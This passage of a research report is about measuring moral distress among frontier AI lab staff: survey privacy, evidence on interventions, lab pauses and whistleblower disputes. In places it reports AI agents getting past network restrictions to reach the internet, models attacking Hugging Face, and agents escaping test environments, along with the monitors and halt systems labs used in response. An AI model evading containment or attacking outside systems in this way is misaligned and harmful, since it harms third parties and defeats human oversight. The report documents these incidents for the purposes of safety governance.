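Small numbers also make changes hard to detect. Suppose the same 20 people answer three months later and 10 report an event, with four people having started reporting one and nobody having stopped. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all four going the same way would be 1 in 8. Even if every change went the same way, at least six people would have to change for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

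A lab that waited for statistical significance would miss most real changes in its teams. However, it doesn't need statistics to follow up a specific report. If one person says the lab released a model without a required test, someone can check the test log that afternoon.

Comparing the same people over time requires linking their answers, for example with a code for each person. An outside body should hold the codes, because a manager could fairly easily work out who was who in a team of 25.

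Privacy also requires a minimum group size for published results. Eight respondents would be reasonable, although any number is somewhat arbitrary. The minimum must also apply to groups whose results someone could work out by subtraction. If the lab published results for a department with 30 respondents and for three of its teams with 26 respondents in total, readers could work out the results for the other four people. If nine people in the department reported events and eight of them were in those teams, readers would know that one of the other four had reported an event.

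A minimum group size does not protect anonymity when everyone gives the same answer. If all eight people in a team report an event, their manager knows what each of them said. The lab could avoid this by reporting "six or more" instead of the exact number. It should report the follow-up answers only for whole departments, because a team may have only one person who approves evaluations, and the answers could identify that person.

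Free-text answers are even riskier. AIWI's cases include a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out which employees had seen leaked information. A similar tool might identify someone by their writing style, so managers should see only a paraphrase of the answers.

Some of the most important teams may be too small to report on. According to one of AIWI's anonymous cases, the safety organisation at xAI had only two or three people for most of 2025. Merging their answers with a larger department's would protect them but hide what they said. An outside interviewer they trusted would probably learn more.

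### People who do not answer

The lowest and highest possible figures, 24% and 44%, are 20 percentage points apart because 20% of the team did not answer. In general, this gap equals the share of people who did not answer. For AI Impacts' survey, which 15% of the people invited took, it would be 85 points. A lab can get a much smaller gap because it can give its staff time during the working day to fill in the form.

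Response rates are also easy to misread. O'Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%. Both figures are defensible, because of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%) and 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the final analysis included 4,260 (4.3%). A lab should publish all of these numbers for its own survey.

The main risk is that upset people are more likely to answer the survey, or less likely if they are afraid. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing its topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", paying people $50 and sending many reminders. It also looked separately at respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines and were unlikely to have taken part out of concern about them. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, the same as the overall median, so the most worried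 people were not responsible for the result.

The lab could run a similar check with part (b) of item 8. If people with little fear of AI report as many shortened tests as people with a lot, that fear probably does not explain the reports. This result would not show that the reports were correct, and the check needs more people than a single team has.

The lab should also watch for a falling response rate. If 80% of a team answered in spring and 40% in summer, staff may have become afraid to answer, tired of surveys or too busy with a launch. The lab should find out which before it relies on the summer results.

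### Records to compare with the answers

Most of the proposed items describe something that should leave a record. A lab could collect the records below for every team, whether or not anyone had complained.

| Record | Possible warning | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time planned and used for each safety test | Tests often end early before a launch | Better tools have made testing faster |
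| Objections, and who overruled them | Managers overrule staff without giving reasons | The objections were weak |
| Exceptions to the safety framework | Exceptions become routine | The framework contains a bad rule |
| Versions of each model tested and released | A late change with no new tests | The change was trivial |
| Departures and transfers by team | People leave soon after objecting | A competitor offered more money |
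| Reports through formal channels | A growing share are anonymous | The lab has only just allowed anonymous reports |

AIWI wants companies to publish several figures of this kind, including how many reports they receive and resolve, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of those who report a problem later leave. It says that no major AI company does so, although a 2024 study it cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

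A large number of reports can be a good sign. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This does not prove that reporting prevented the fines and lawsuits, but it does mean a lab should not praise a team merely because nobody in it has objected.

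The reasons for a departure may be disputed, as they are for the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), one of the three, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. A personnel file that said only "misconduct" would preserve only the company's account. The lab should record the employee's explanation beside its own, and an outsider should decide how to classify the case.

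The survey is most useful where it disagrees with the records. If six people say that someone cut their tests short but the logs show that every test ran for its full planned time, the planned times may be too short or the logs may be wrong. If the logs show many shortened tests but nobody reports this in the survey, the staff may have good reasons to think the tests were long enough, or they may have stopped minding. A lab needs both the survey and the logs to notice either mismatch.

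### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

An anonymous survey of frontier lab staff already exists. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The main part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension another ten. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what discourages them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. These overlap with the proposed questions about speaking up and what followed, but AIWI does not list moral distress among the survey's topics.

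Every question is optional, including which company a person works for. This creates an obvious difficulty, because AIWI has to check that anonymous respondents really work at a lab. It uses four methods:

- It recruits people in ways that give some initial evidence of who they are.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside one of these companies should be able to answer.
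- It removes sets of answers that contradict each other.

These checks should catch most pranksters. They would be less effective against a former employee, who might know the same trivia, or a current employee who answered twice. They may also worry the people AIWI wants to reach. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify anyone, but a nervous employee would want it to say so.

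AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The results will be more useful for identifying the kinds of obstacles staff face than for estimating how common they are, because participation is voluntary and the most frustrated staff may be the most likely to take part. AIWI also campaigns for better protection of whistleblowers, so it has a stake in the findings. It does not intend to compare companies, and could not do so reliably because participants can leave out their employer's name.

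An outside survey like this one can reach people who would not trust one from their own employer. But only the lab knows the size of each team and what the test logs contain, and that information is needed to tell whether the answers predict anything.

### Testing whether the scores come before incidents

To test whether moral distress predicts safety incidents, researchers would have to survey many teams and count the incidents that followed. They should decide what counts as an incident before they see any data. The list might include a release without a required test, a dangerous ability that testers should have found but didn't, and a test environment accidentally connected to the internet, like the one behind Anthropic's break-ins in 2026. Two people from outside the lab would classify each case separately, without seeing the survey results, and the researchers would publish how often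 the two agreed.

The coders should search every team's records equally hard. If they searched harder in teams with high scores, they would find more incidents there even if those teams had no more than others. They should also date each incident by when it happened, not when someone noticed it. Otherwise, a March survey could seem to have predicted a mistake that was made in January but discovered in June.

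The analysis would test whether a team's score in one quarter predicted incidents in the next, after adjusting for the team's earlier incidents and the number of models it tested. The researchers should also test how much incidents raise later scores. They should test the events, the distress ratings and the fear of AI separately as predictors, and compare each with predictions from the lab's records alone. If planned and actual testing times predicted incidents as well as the questionnaire did, the lab could drop the questionnaire.

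Such a study would need to be large. Suppose that incidents follow 10% of low scores and 20% of high scores, and that half the scores are high. The researchers would need about 400 results, each covering one team for one quarter, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Fifty teams could provide these in two years if each team's results were independent from quarter to quarter. But a team that is careless in one quarter tends to be careless in the next, and even a correlation of 0.1 between a team's quarters could raise the number of teams needed to about 85. One lab may not have that many teams doing comparable safety work, so several labs would probably have to take part.

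If the lab acts on the scores during the study, it may prevent the incidents that the scores would have predicted, making a good warning system look useless. Keeping the scores from managers for two years would solve this, but the researchers might know about a dangerous release and say nothing. A reasonable compromise is for the researchers to pass on any report of a specific, serious danger, record the teams where they intervened, and analyse the results with and without those teams.

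The researchers should choose a cut-off using the first year's data and test it on the second year's, because a cut-off almost always performs better on the data used to choose it. The estimate would still be imprecise. If 20 teams had incidents in the second year and the survey had flagged 14 of them beforehand, its sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%.

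## What reduces moral distress, and does that make work safer?

Some hospital programmes have lowered moral distress scores, but distress did not change in six of the nine studies that had a comparison group. None of the studies appears to have shown that errors fell along with distress. Most programmes help staff cope with an obstacle or talk about it but do not remove it. AI companies have recently changed some working conditions more directly by delaying their own work, but they do not cite staff distress as a reason.

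### The person, the conversation and the cause

Suppose the nurses on a ward think a dying patient needs stronger pain relief, but the night doctor won't change the prescription. A resilience course might help the nurses sleep after their shifts, and a debriefing might help them and the doctor understand each other. But the next patient may still be in pain unless the hospital changes how it handles prescriptions at night.

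Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, mapped 32 studies of programmes meant to influence moral distress. The review has seven categories, which fit into three broader groups:

| Aimed at | Kinds of programme | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Education, resilience and mindfulness training, reflective writing | 18 |
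| The conversation | Ethics discussions, debriefings, joint rounds | 10 |
| The cause | Moral distress consultation, changes to policy or tools | 4 |

Schwartz Rounds, in which staff from all parts of a hospital meet to talk about the emotional side of their work, belong in the second group. None of the 32 studies appears to have tested them.

Lang-Illievich and colleagues also recorded the timing of each programme. Twenty-four helped staff around the time of the troubling event, and seven helped them deal with the feelings it left behind. Only one, described in a 2018 study by Bosshardt and colleagues, was mainly meant to prevent the distress. It gave nurses at an American academic medical centre the authority to request a palliative care consultation on their own. Three other programmes had prevention as a secondary aim.

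That study was not among the eight that reported a clear reduction in distress. The policy may still have improved patients' care, even if the nurses' scores hardly moved. A policy that removed one of the 21 situations on the revised Moral Distress Scale could lower a nurse's total by at most 16 points out of 336. A hospital that judged the policy by the total alone might drop a useful change.

Researchers recommend organisational changes more often than they test them. *When Ethics Hurts*, a review of moral distress among emergency nurses, found that the most frequently discussed remedies were organisational strategies such as safe staffing and lower workloads. Yet none of the 32 programmes consisted mainly of hiring more staff. This is partly because the reviewers excluded staffing changes that nobody had evaluated for their effect on moral distress. Courses are also easier to study, because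 a researcher can deliver one to a single ward within a grant period.

### What the reviews and trials found

A 2021 systematic review led by Georgina Morley concluded that most programmes were educational, that the studies were weak, and that no single programme had been shown to work. Several later reviews reached the same conclusion, according to Lang-Illievich and colleagues. Their own review does not estimate how large the effects were or how long they lasted, but it does record their direction. Twenty-one studies measured moral distress directly and gave a usable result:

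| Design | Less distress | No significant change | Mixed results or more distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison group without randomisation | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| No comparison group | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Studies without a comparison group are hard to interpret because distress tends to fall after a peak even without help. Suppose a ward's average on the Moral Distress Thermometer is usually about 3 out of 10 but rises to 6 in a bad month, and the ward responds by arranging a course. The average will probably be nearer 3 again a few weeks later, whether or not the course helped.

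The four randomised trials are the best place to look for an effect:

| Trial | Participants | Programme | Distress compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molazem et al. (2013) | Iranian nurses in critical care | Education based on the "4A" model | Lower |
| Abbasi et al. (2019) | Iranian intensive care nurses | "Moral empowerment" course | Lower |
| Saeedi et al. (2019) | Iranian intensive care nurses | Writing about their experiences | No significant difference |
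| Brännström et al. (2025) | Swedish ward staff in several professions | Group conversations about ethics | No significant difference |

The four As stand for ask, affirm, assess and act. Nurses ask themselves whether they are distressed, acknowledge it, work out where it comes from and decide what to do.

Both successful trials tested education, which counts in its favour. But the nurses knew whether they had taken the course, and they rated their own distress afterwards. Some may have given lower ratings because they expected the course to help or wanted to please the people who ran it. Lang-Illievich and colleagues could not tell from either report whether the outcome assessors knew which nurses had taken the course.

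The Swedish trial is the only one that randomised whole groups of staff instead of individuals. This suits a programme about conversation, because participants would otherwise pass on what they had learned to control-group colleagues on the same ward. The trial measured moral distress with both the MMD-HP and the thermometer, and found no significant change. Among the studies without randomisation, only one clearly accounted for other differences between its groups, and it found no change either.

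Wocial, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress*, tested ethics discussions meant to reduce moral distress, strengthen people's sense that they could act, and improve how they saw their workplace. They used a crossover design, in which participants take part in the programme at one stage and serve as a comparison at another. Lang-Illievich and colleagues list the study among the controlled studies that found no change in distress.

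Conversation may still help despite these results, because a small study can easily miss a modest benefit, and people may value a discussion that doesn't lower their distress score. But a lab that spent its whole budget for reducing distress on discussion groups would be relying on weak evidence.

### Did patients become safer?

A 2017 study of ethics and communication rounds in a paediatric intensive care unit, also led by Wocial, probably came closest of the 32 studies to measuring safety. According to its title, both moral distress and the length of patients' stays decreased. However, Lang-Illievich and colleagues do not count it among the eight studies with a clear reduction in distress.

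Length of stay is also a poor measure of safety. A child may leave intensive care sooner because treatment went well, because the hospital moved them too early, or because the team and the family agreed to stop treatment and the child died. A shorter stay might be good for the child in the first and third cases, but only a review of individual records would show why each child's stay was shorter.

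Hospitals have some evidence that a course can lower distress scores for a while, but almost no evidence that lowering them prevents mistakes. A hospital could test this fairly cheaply by adding an audit of patient records to its next trial.

### How a moral distress consultation works

An ethics consultation usually deals with a question about one patient, such as whether to continue treatment. A moral distress consultation begins with the staff and looks for whatever is stopping them from doing what they think is right. The University of Virginia runs one of the best-known services. *Moral Distress Consultation Services* (Amos, Whitehead and Epstein, 2024), co-written by two of the university's nursing researchers, explains that distress often reflects problems in the workplace, such as too few staff or poor teamwork, so the case that upsets a nurse may be one of many with the same cause.

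The invented case of the patient in pain can illustrate how a consultation might go from a single complaint to its source:

1. A nurse asks for help. *Addressing clinician moral distress* describes a service that combined ethics and moral distress consultation, in which clinicians paged an on-call consultant who directed them to the right kind of help.
2. The consultant meets the staff and asks what they think should happen and what is preventing it. The nurses want a stronger dose, and the night doctor won't prescribe one over the telephone.
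3. Together they look for causes beyond this patient. Nobody on the ward reviews pain relief before the day doctors go home, and the hospital has one doctor covering six wards at night.
4. They decide who could remove each cause. The ward can start an evening review next week, but only a senior manager can pay for a second night doctor.
5. Someone checks a month later whether the review has started, whether the manager has answered, and whether patients still wait all night for pain relief.

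A consultation is most likely to fail at the fourth step, because a consultant can identify the need for a second doctor but can't hire one. Lang-Illievich and colleagues classify the two studies of system-wide moral distress consultation mainly as support for staff around the event, and secondarily as a way to remove the cause. Both studies measured distress with the thermometer, but a lower score wouldn't show whether the hospital had hired anyone. To judge whether consultations make care safer, a hospital could count how many recommended changes its managers made and how often the same problem came back.

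An AI lab could use the same steps. The evaluator who wanted two more weeks might start by complaining about a manager. The consultant might then find that the testing team always receives the final version of a model late, and that the company announces release dates before anyone knows how long testing will take. Replacing the manager would fix neither problem. The consultant would need direct access to an executive who could move a release date and who had a deadline to reply.

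### Can support hide a hazard?

Counselling or a mindfulness course may calm the evaluator but leave the model untested. This may even increase the danger, because an executive who watches only the distress score will think the problem is solved and may be less likely to check the test logs.

Supporters of such programmes can reply that exhausted, isolated people stop giving useful warnings because they leave or stop noticing problems. *Mapping the conceptualisation, contributing factors and interventions of moral distress*, a review of research on healthcare workers in Africa, found that most organisational support, such as ethics discussions and extra staff, had not been put in place. Counselling and similar help were often missing too, and staff relied on colleagues, family and prayer. One clinician described the result: "You survive, then you become desensitised." Someone who gets help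 before reaching that point may keep objecting for years.

Programmes that explicitly tried to strengthen people's ability to act on their judgement offer slight evidence for this reply. Lang-Illievich and colleagues' review included seven such programmes, of which three worked at the level of the whole organisation and four addressed the cause of the distress as a main or secondary aim. But much of this pattern comes from a single consultation programme, and it shows what the designers intended, not whether staff spoke up more afterwards.

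A lab could check which side is right about its own programme by seeing whether staff keep objecting as their distress falls. They should if support keeps them able to speak. If it only makes them comfortable, they should object less, even though managers are still cutting tests short.

| Distress | Objections from staff | Tests cut short, according to the logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
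| Falls | Fall | Fall | The obstacle is going away |
| Falls | Stay the same or rise | Stay the same | Staff are coping better and still speaking up |
| Falls | Fall | Stay the same | Staff have got used to the problem or given up |
| Rises | Rise | Stay the same | Staff have become more alert to the problem |

The last row describes a programme that may be working even though the score has got worse. One of the studies without a comparison group did report an increase in distress. The programme may have made people notice more problems, or conditions may have worsened for some other reason.

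Labs should still offer counselling, because people deserve it for their own sake, but they should not treat it as a safety measure. They should also refer whatever staff are distressed about to someone who can investigate it.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

The most extensive published example of an ethics programme for AI and software teams comes from Google. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops with the company's engineering teams between 2019 and 2025. Facilitators use stories about how a technology might affect people, and ask participants to look at their project from other people's points of view. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) describes a four-step format, adapted to each team's work, that aims to make participants better at noticing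 ethical issues, deliberating and deciding about them, and committing to act.

Lange and colleagues list 24 ways the workshops can fail, grouped under five conditions for engineers to take them seriously. Engineers must find the content relevant, feel that everyone can speak, see the issues as partly their own responsibility, respect the facilitator's knowledge, and think the exercise supports their project. When senior people dominate, for example, junior staff keep their doubts to themselves and the group reaches only superficial agreement.

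This list is useful for planning discussions at a frontier lab, but it isn't evidence that the workshops reduce moral distress or make products safer. The teams volunteered, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. Nobody formally measured outcomes. The people who analysed the workshops had also developed and run them, and they describe their list of failures as hypotheses that others should test.

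The workshops mainly address a different problem from the evaluator's. Lange and colleagues cite earlier research in which engineers rarely raised ethical issues unprompted, and often passed responsibility to managers or the law when asked about them. A workshop might help such engineers notice a risk, but the evaluator already sees the risk and lacks the power to delay the release. Teaching more people on the team to see it, without giving them that power, may leave more of them distressed.

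That could still be an improvement, because eleven people are harder to ignore than one. Lange and colleagues suggest signs of success that would help show whether it was an improvement, such as junior staff speaking substantively and the team taking follow-up actions. A lab could record these for each workshop and check whether any follow-up action delayed a launch.

### OpenAI's pause and release reviews

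OpenAI changed its employees' working conditions more abruptly in September 2026. On the 20th, an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses* (2026) quotes the company's reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, and it ended on 1 October.

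OpenAI has since made safety reviews a regular part of its work. Its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says it has already held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

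This could help someone like the evaluator. Under a fixed release date, the evaluator has to persuade a manager that the model needs more tests, whereas under a strict review, the people who want to release the model have to show that it has been tested enough. If the results are unclear, the release should wait, and nobody has to risk their career by objecting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI proposed a similar principle for training: "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

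The practical effect depends on who conducts the reviews and what happens when they disagree with a launch team. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same document, says that an internal safety advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The reviewers could still face the same pressure as the evaluator, but higher up in the company. Counting how many models failed a review, and how many of those the company released anyway, would show how independent the reviewers are.

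OpenAI also has a rule that makes doubt a reason to stop work, which is what the evaluator wanted. Fortune (2026) reported in August that staff must immediately pause the training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert from the automated monitors is false. This rule applies to alerts from software, but a lab could adopt a similar one for people, under which a release waits if nobody has answered an evaluator's written objection.

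Rules like this need checking against what happens in practice. In the September incident, the monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. That seems slower than the August rule allowed. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed will help a worried researcher only if they are allowed to give the order or can quickly reach someone who is.

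OpenAI attributes these changes to security incidents and to the growing abilities of its models. In its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited an earlier break-in by its models at Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest risk level on its scale for hacking ability. It did not cite staff distress. Many employees were alarmed at the time, but the incidents are enough to explain the pauses, and there is no evidence that distress caused them.

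### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed the weeks mainly to improve both. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

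As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. The wait is as long as the two weeks the evaluator asked for, but it restricts how the company uses a model internally and does not by itself give anyone more time to test a model before release. It may still help staff who worry about what a new model could do inside the company, if they can use the 14 days to examine it and someone will act on what they find.

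The six-week delay has a similar limit, because whether it relieves pressure on testers depends on the rest of the schedule. If Anthropic starts training six weeks later and also moves the release date by six weeks, testers have as much time as before, but they may have less if it keeps the original release date. The company could publish the schedule once the model is out.

Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one set of models and turned to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed out that the essay described other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Records of who moved, and for how long, would help show whether the delay was real.

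In a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted in September, Anthropic mentioned the letter about the pace of AI development that many of its staff and some of its leaders had signed that summer. Executives therefore knew about the concern, and some shared it, but this doesn't show that the concern led to the delay, which Amodei explained differently.

In the same article, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler called the companies' temporary changes of pace "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Predictability also matters to staff. A sudden pause helps whoever is testing a model that month, but an evaluator who knows that every release must wait for complete results can plan the tests properly and doesn't have to fight for time.

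Neither company appears to have published measurements of staff distress from before and after its changes. OpenAI's would be hard to interpret, because the incident that caused the pause probably frightened people while the pause may have reassured them. Anthropic's delay followed no incident, so surveying its staff before and after the new training run begins would be a somewhat better test.

### Testing a remedy at a lab

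A lab could learn more from an experiment. If it had 40 testing teams, it could randomly assign ten to each of four groups. The first group would get counselling, the second would get the authority to delay a release by up to two weeks, and the third would get both. The fourth would carry on as before until the trial ended, then get whatever had worked.

The lab could measure the quality of testing without waiting for an accident by asking outsiders to hide known faults in practice models and counting how many each team finds. If teams with counselling find more although their deadlines haven't changed, distress was probably causing mistakes. If only the teams with the authority to delay find more, lack of time was probably the main problem, and distress was at most a sign of it. With ten teams in each group, the lab would detect only a large effect, so finding no difference wouldn't mean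 that neither remedy works.

The two-week limit would prevent one anxious evaluator from blocking a model indefinitely. After two weeks, an executive would have to extend the delay or release the model, and give reasons in writing. The lab should also track how often evaluators use their new authority. If nobody uses it for a year and the logs show tests still ending early, evaluators are probably afraid to use it.

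## How could the data be suppressed or distorted?

A lab could lose or distort the results of a distress survey at every step, from employees deciding how to answer to the lab publishing the findings. No AI company is publicly known to have suppressed such a survey, but no frontier lab appears to have published one. The related cases documented at AI companies mostly involve staff who had reason to fear speaking and information that companies kept from outsiders.

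| Step | What can go wrong | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The lab decides whether to ask | It runs no survey, or leaves out questions about blocked work | Nobody outside knows the questions or the date of the last survey |
| Staff answer | Frightened people report nothing, or don't reply | Logs show shortened tests that nobody reported |
| Analysts group the answers | A manager works out who gave which answer | Fewer people answer the next survey |
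| Someone writes a summary | A lab-wide average hides the worst team | The summary has percentages but no counts |
| Lawyers review the results | They restrict who may read them | The people who could fix the problem never see the results |
| Executives report to the board | They leave out bad news | The board cannot get the full results |
| The lab judges managers on their scores | Managers improve the score but not the testing | Scores improve while the logs stay the same |

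### Reasons not to ask

In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and blames the attack on the company's internal culture. A cautious lawyer who read these allegations might advise another lab not to survey its staff. If 30% of testers reported inadequate tests in March and a model attacked another company in July, the survey would be evidence that the lab had known its tests were inadequate.

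However, a company can also face blame for failing to look. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. A lab would probably be in the strongest position if it asked its staff and then fixed what they reported, and in the weakest if it asked and did nothing. The advice not to ask therefore makes most sense for a lab that doesn't expect to act on the answers.

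Outsiders who ask questions can also meet resistance. In 2025 AIWI, the nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and one company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* because he was still trying to work with it. He said AIWI was comfortable with its legal position but regretted the time and energy the dispute took. Only his account is public. The letter concerned the campaign, not AIWI's anonymous survey of lab staff, but anyone planning an outside survey will probably need a lawyer.

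### Exit agreements and fear of reprisal

OpenAI was criticised in May 2024 for requiring departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed this policy.

While the policy lasted, former employees who publicly described a blocked safety test might have lost a large part of their savings. Silence from people who left OpenAI before the policy ended is therefore weak evidence that they had no complaints. The effect on a survey of current staff is less clear, but people who expect to sign such an agreement when they leave may already be guarded in their answers.

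In July 2024 insiders also said that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators asked the company about the agreements. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, they also asked whether the company followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October.

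Employees can still be afraid to speak up after a restrictive contract is removed. Some AI employees told AIWI they suspected that reporting would be useless, or even a trap. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took training on how to report wrongdoing. If so, an employee could attract attention just by finding out how to report. A confidential survey may also look like a trap, and people who fear blacklisting or losing their shares, as many in the Movchan survey did, can easily avoid it by answering that nothing happened.

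Past dismissals also affect what people are willing to write. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he wrote a memo criticising the company's security. Zvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's account, although OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Curi reported the dismissals the next day. OpenAI defended the decision on 9 October, a day after the three posted a letter about it, and some accounts wrongly give that as the date of the announcement.

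OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had reason to worry about security, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The company denied dismissing the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out.

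The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denies.

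The dispute depends on what the three researchers shared, with whom, and whether a rule clearly forbade it. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI those questions in a letter dated 29 October, with a deadline of 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had disappearing messages turned on. That setting could hide a leak, but many people use it for ordinary privacy. It may also have deleted messages that would have cleared the researchers.

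Both accounts could be partly true, because a company's definition of "sensitive" may cover more than its researchers regard as confidential. OpenAI has not publicly described what the three did in enough detail for an outsider to judge.

The effect on other staff depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues don't know which rule the three broke, they can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones may stop talking to outside evaluators. A more specific explanation would help, though the company may have to protect its secrets and its former employees' privacy.

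The chilling effect is plausible but unproven, because nobody has published a measurement of it. Surveys before and after 1 October could have shown whether fewer people answered and whether more of them cited fear of the consequences.

### What the companies promise

Staff will probably judge a confidential survey partly by how their employer treats formal complaints. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies about their whistleblowing policies. Z.ai, a Chinese company, declined to answer that part of the questionnaire.

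| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection and a promise of confidentiality for named reports | Yes, with no technical protection specified | Yes, with the same protections as OpenAI | Yes, with technical protection |
| Are there deadlines? | None | None | No answer | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |
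| Could confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses deter people from raising AI risks? | Only in public | No answer | No such clauses | Only in public |
| Does the policy cover pressure to compromise safety standards? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is closest to moral distress. In 2025, an evaluator who felt pressure to approve an unfinished test could have reported it under three of the four policies. The fourth, xAI's, covered only violations of laws and regulations, which most shortened tests probably don't break.

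OpenAI and xAI set no deadlines for investigating complaints, so either lab could suppress a complaint by never finishing the investigation. Google DeepMind's policy lets people go to a regulator or another outsider if the company misses a deadline.

OpenAI also claimed to fully protect disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail, which would cover disclosures to journalists and civil-society groups. But its accompanying note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations, so the policy might not protect an employee who relied on the claim and spoke to an outside safety group. OpenAI's note on exit agreements also has an exception, because some people have signed mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which they and the company promise not to criticise each other.

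The companies supplied these answers themselves, and they may apply a good policy badly. Google DeepMind's answers look the strongest on deadlines, yet AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three for its whistleblowing system. The evaluation covered Google as a whole, not just its AI laboratory, so the two findings may not conflict. The statistics that AIWI wants companies to publish could settle such doubts.

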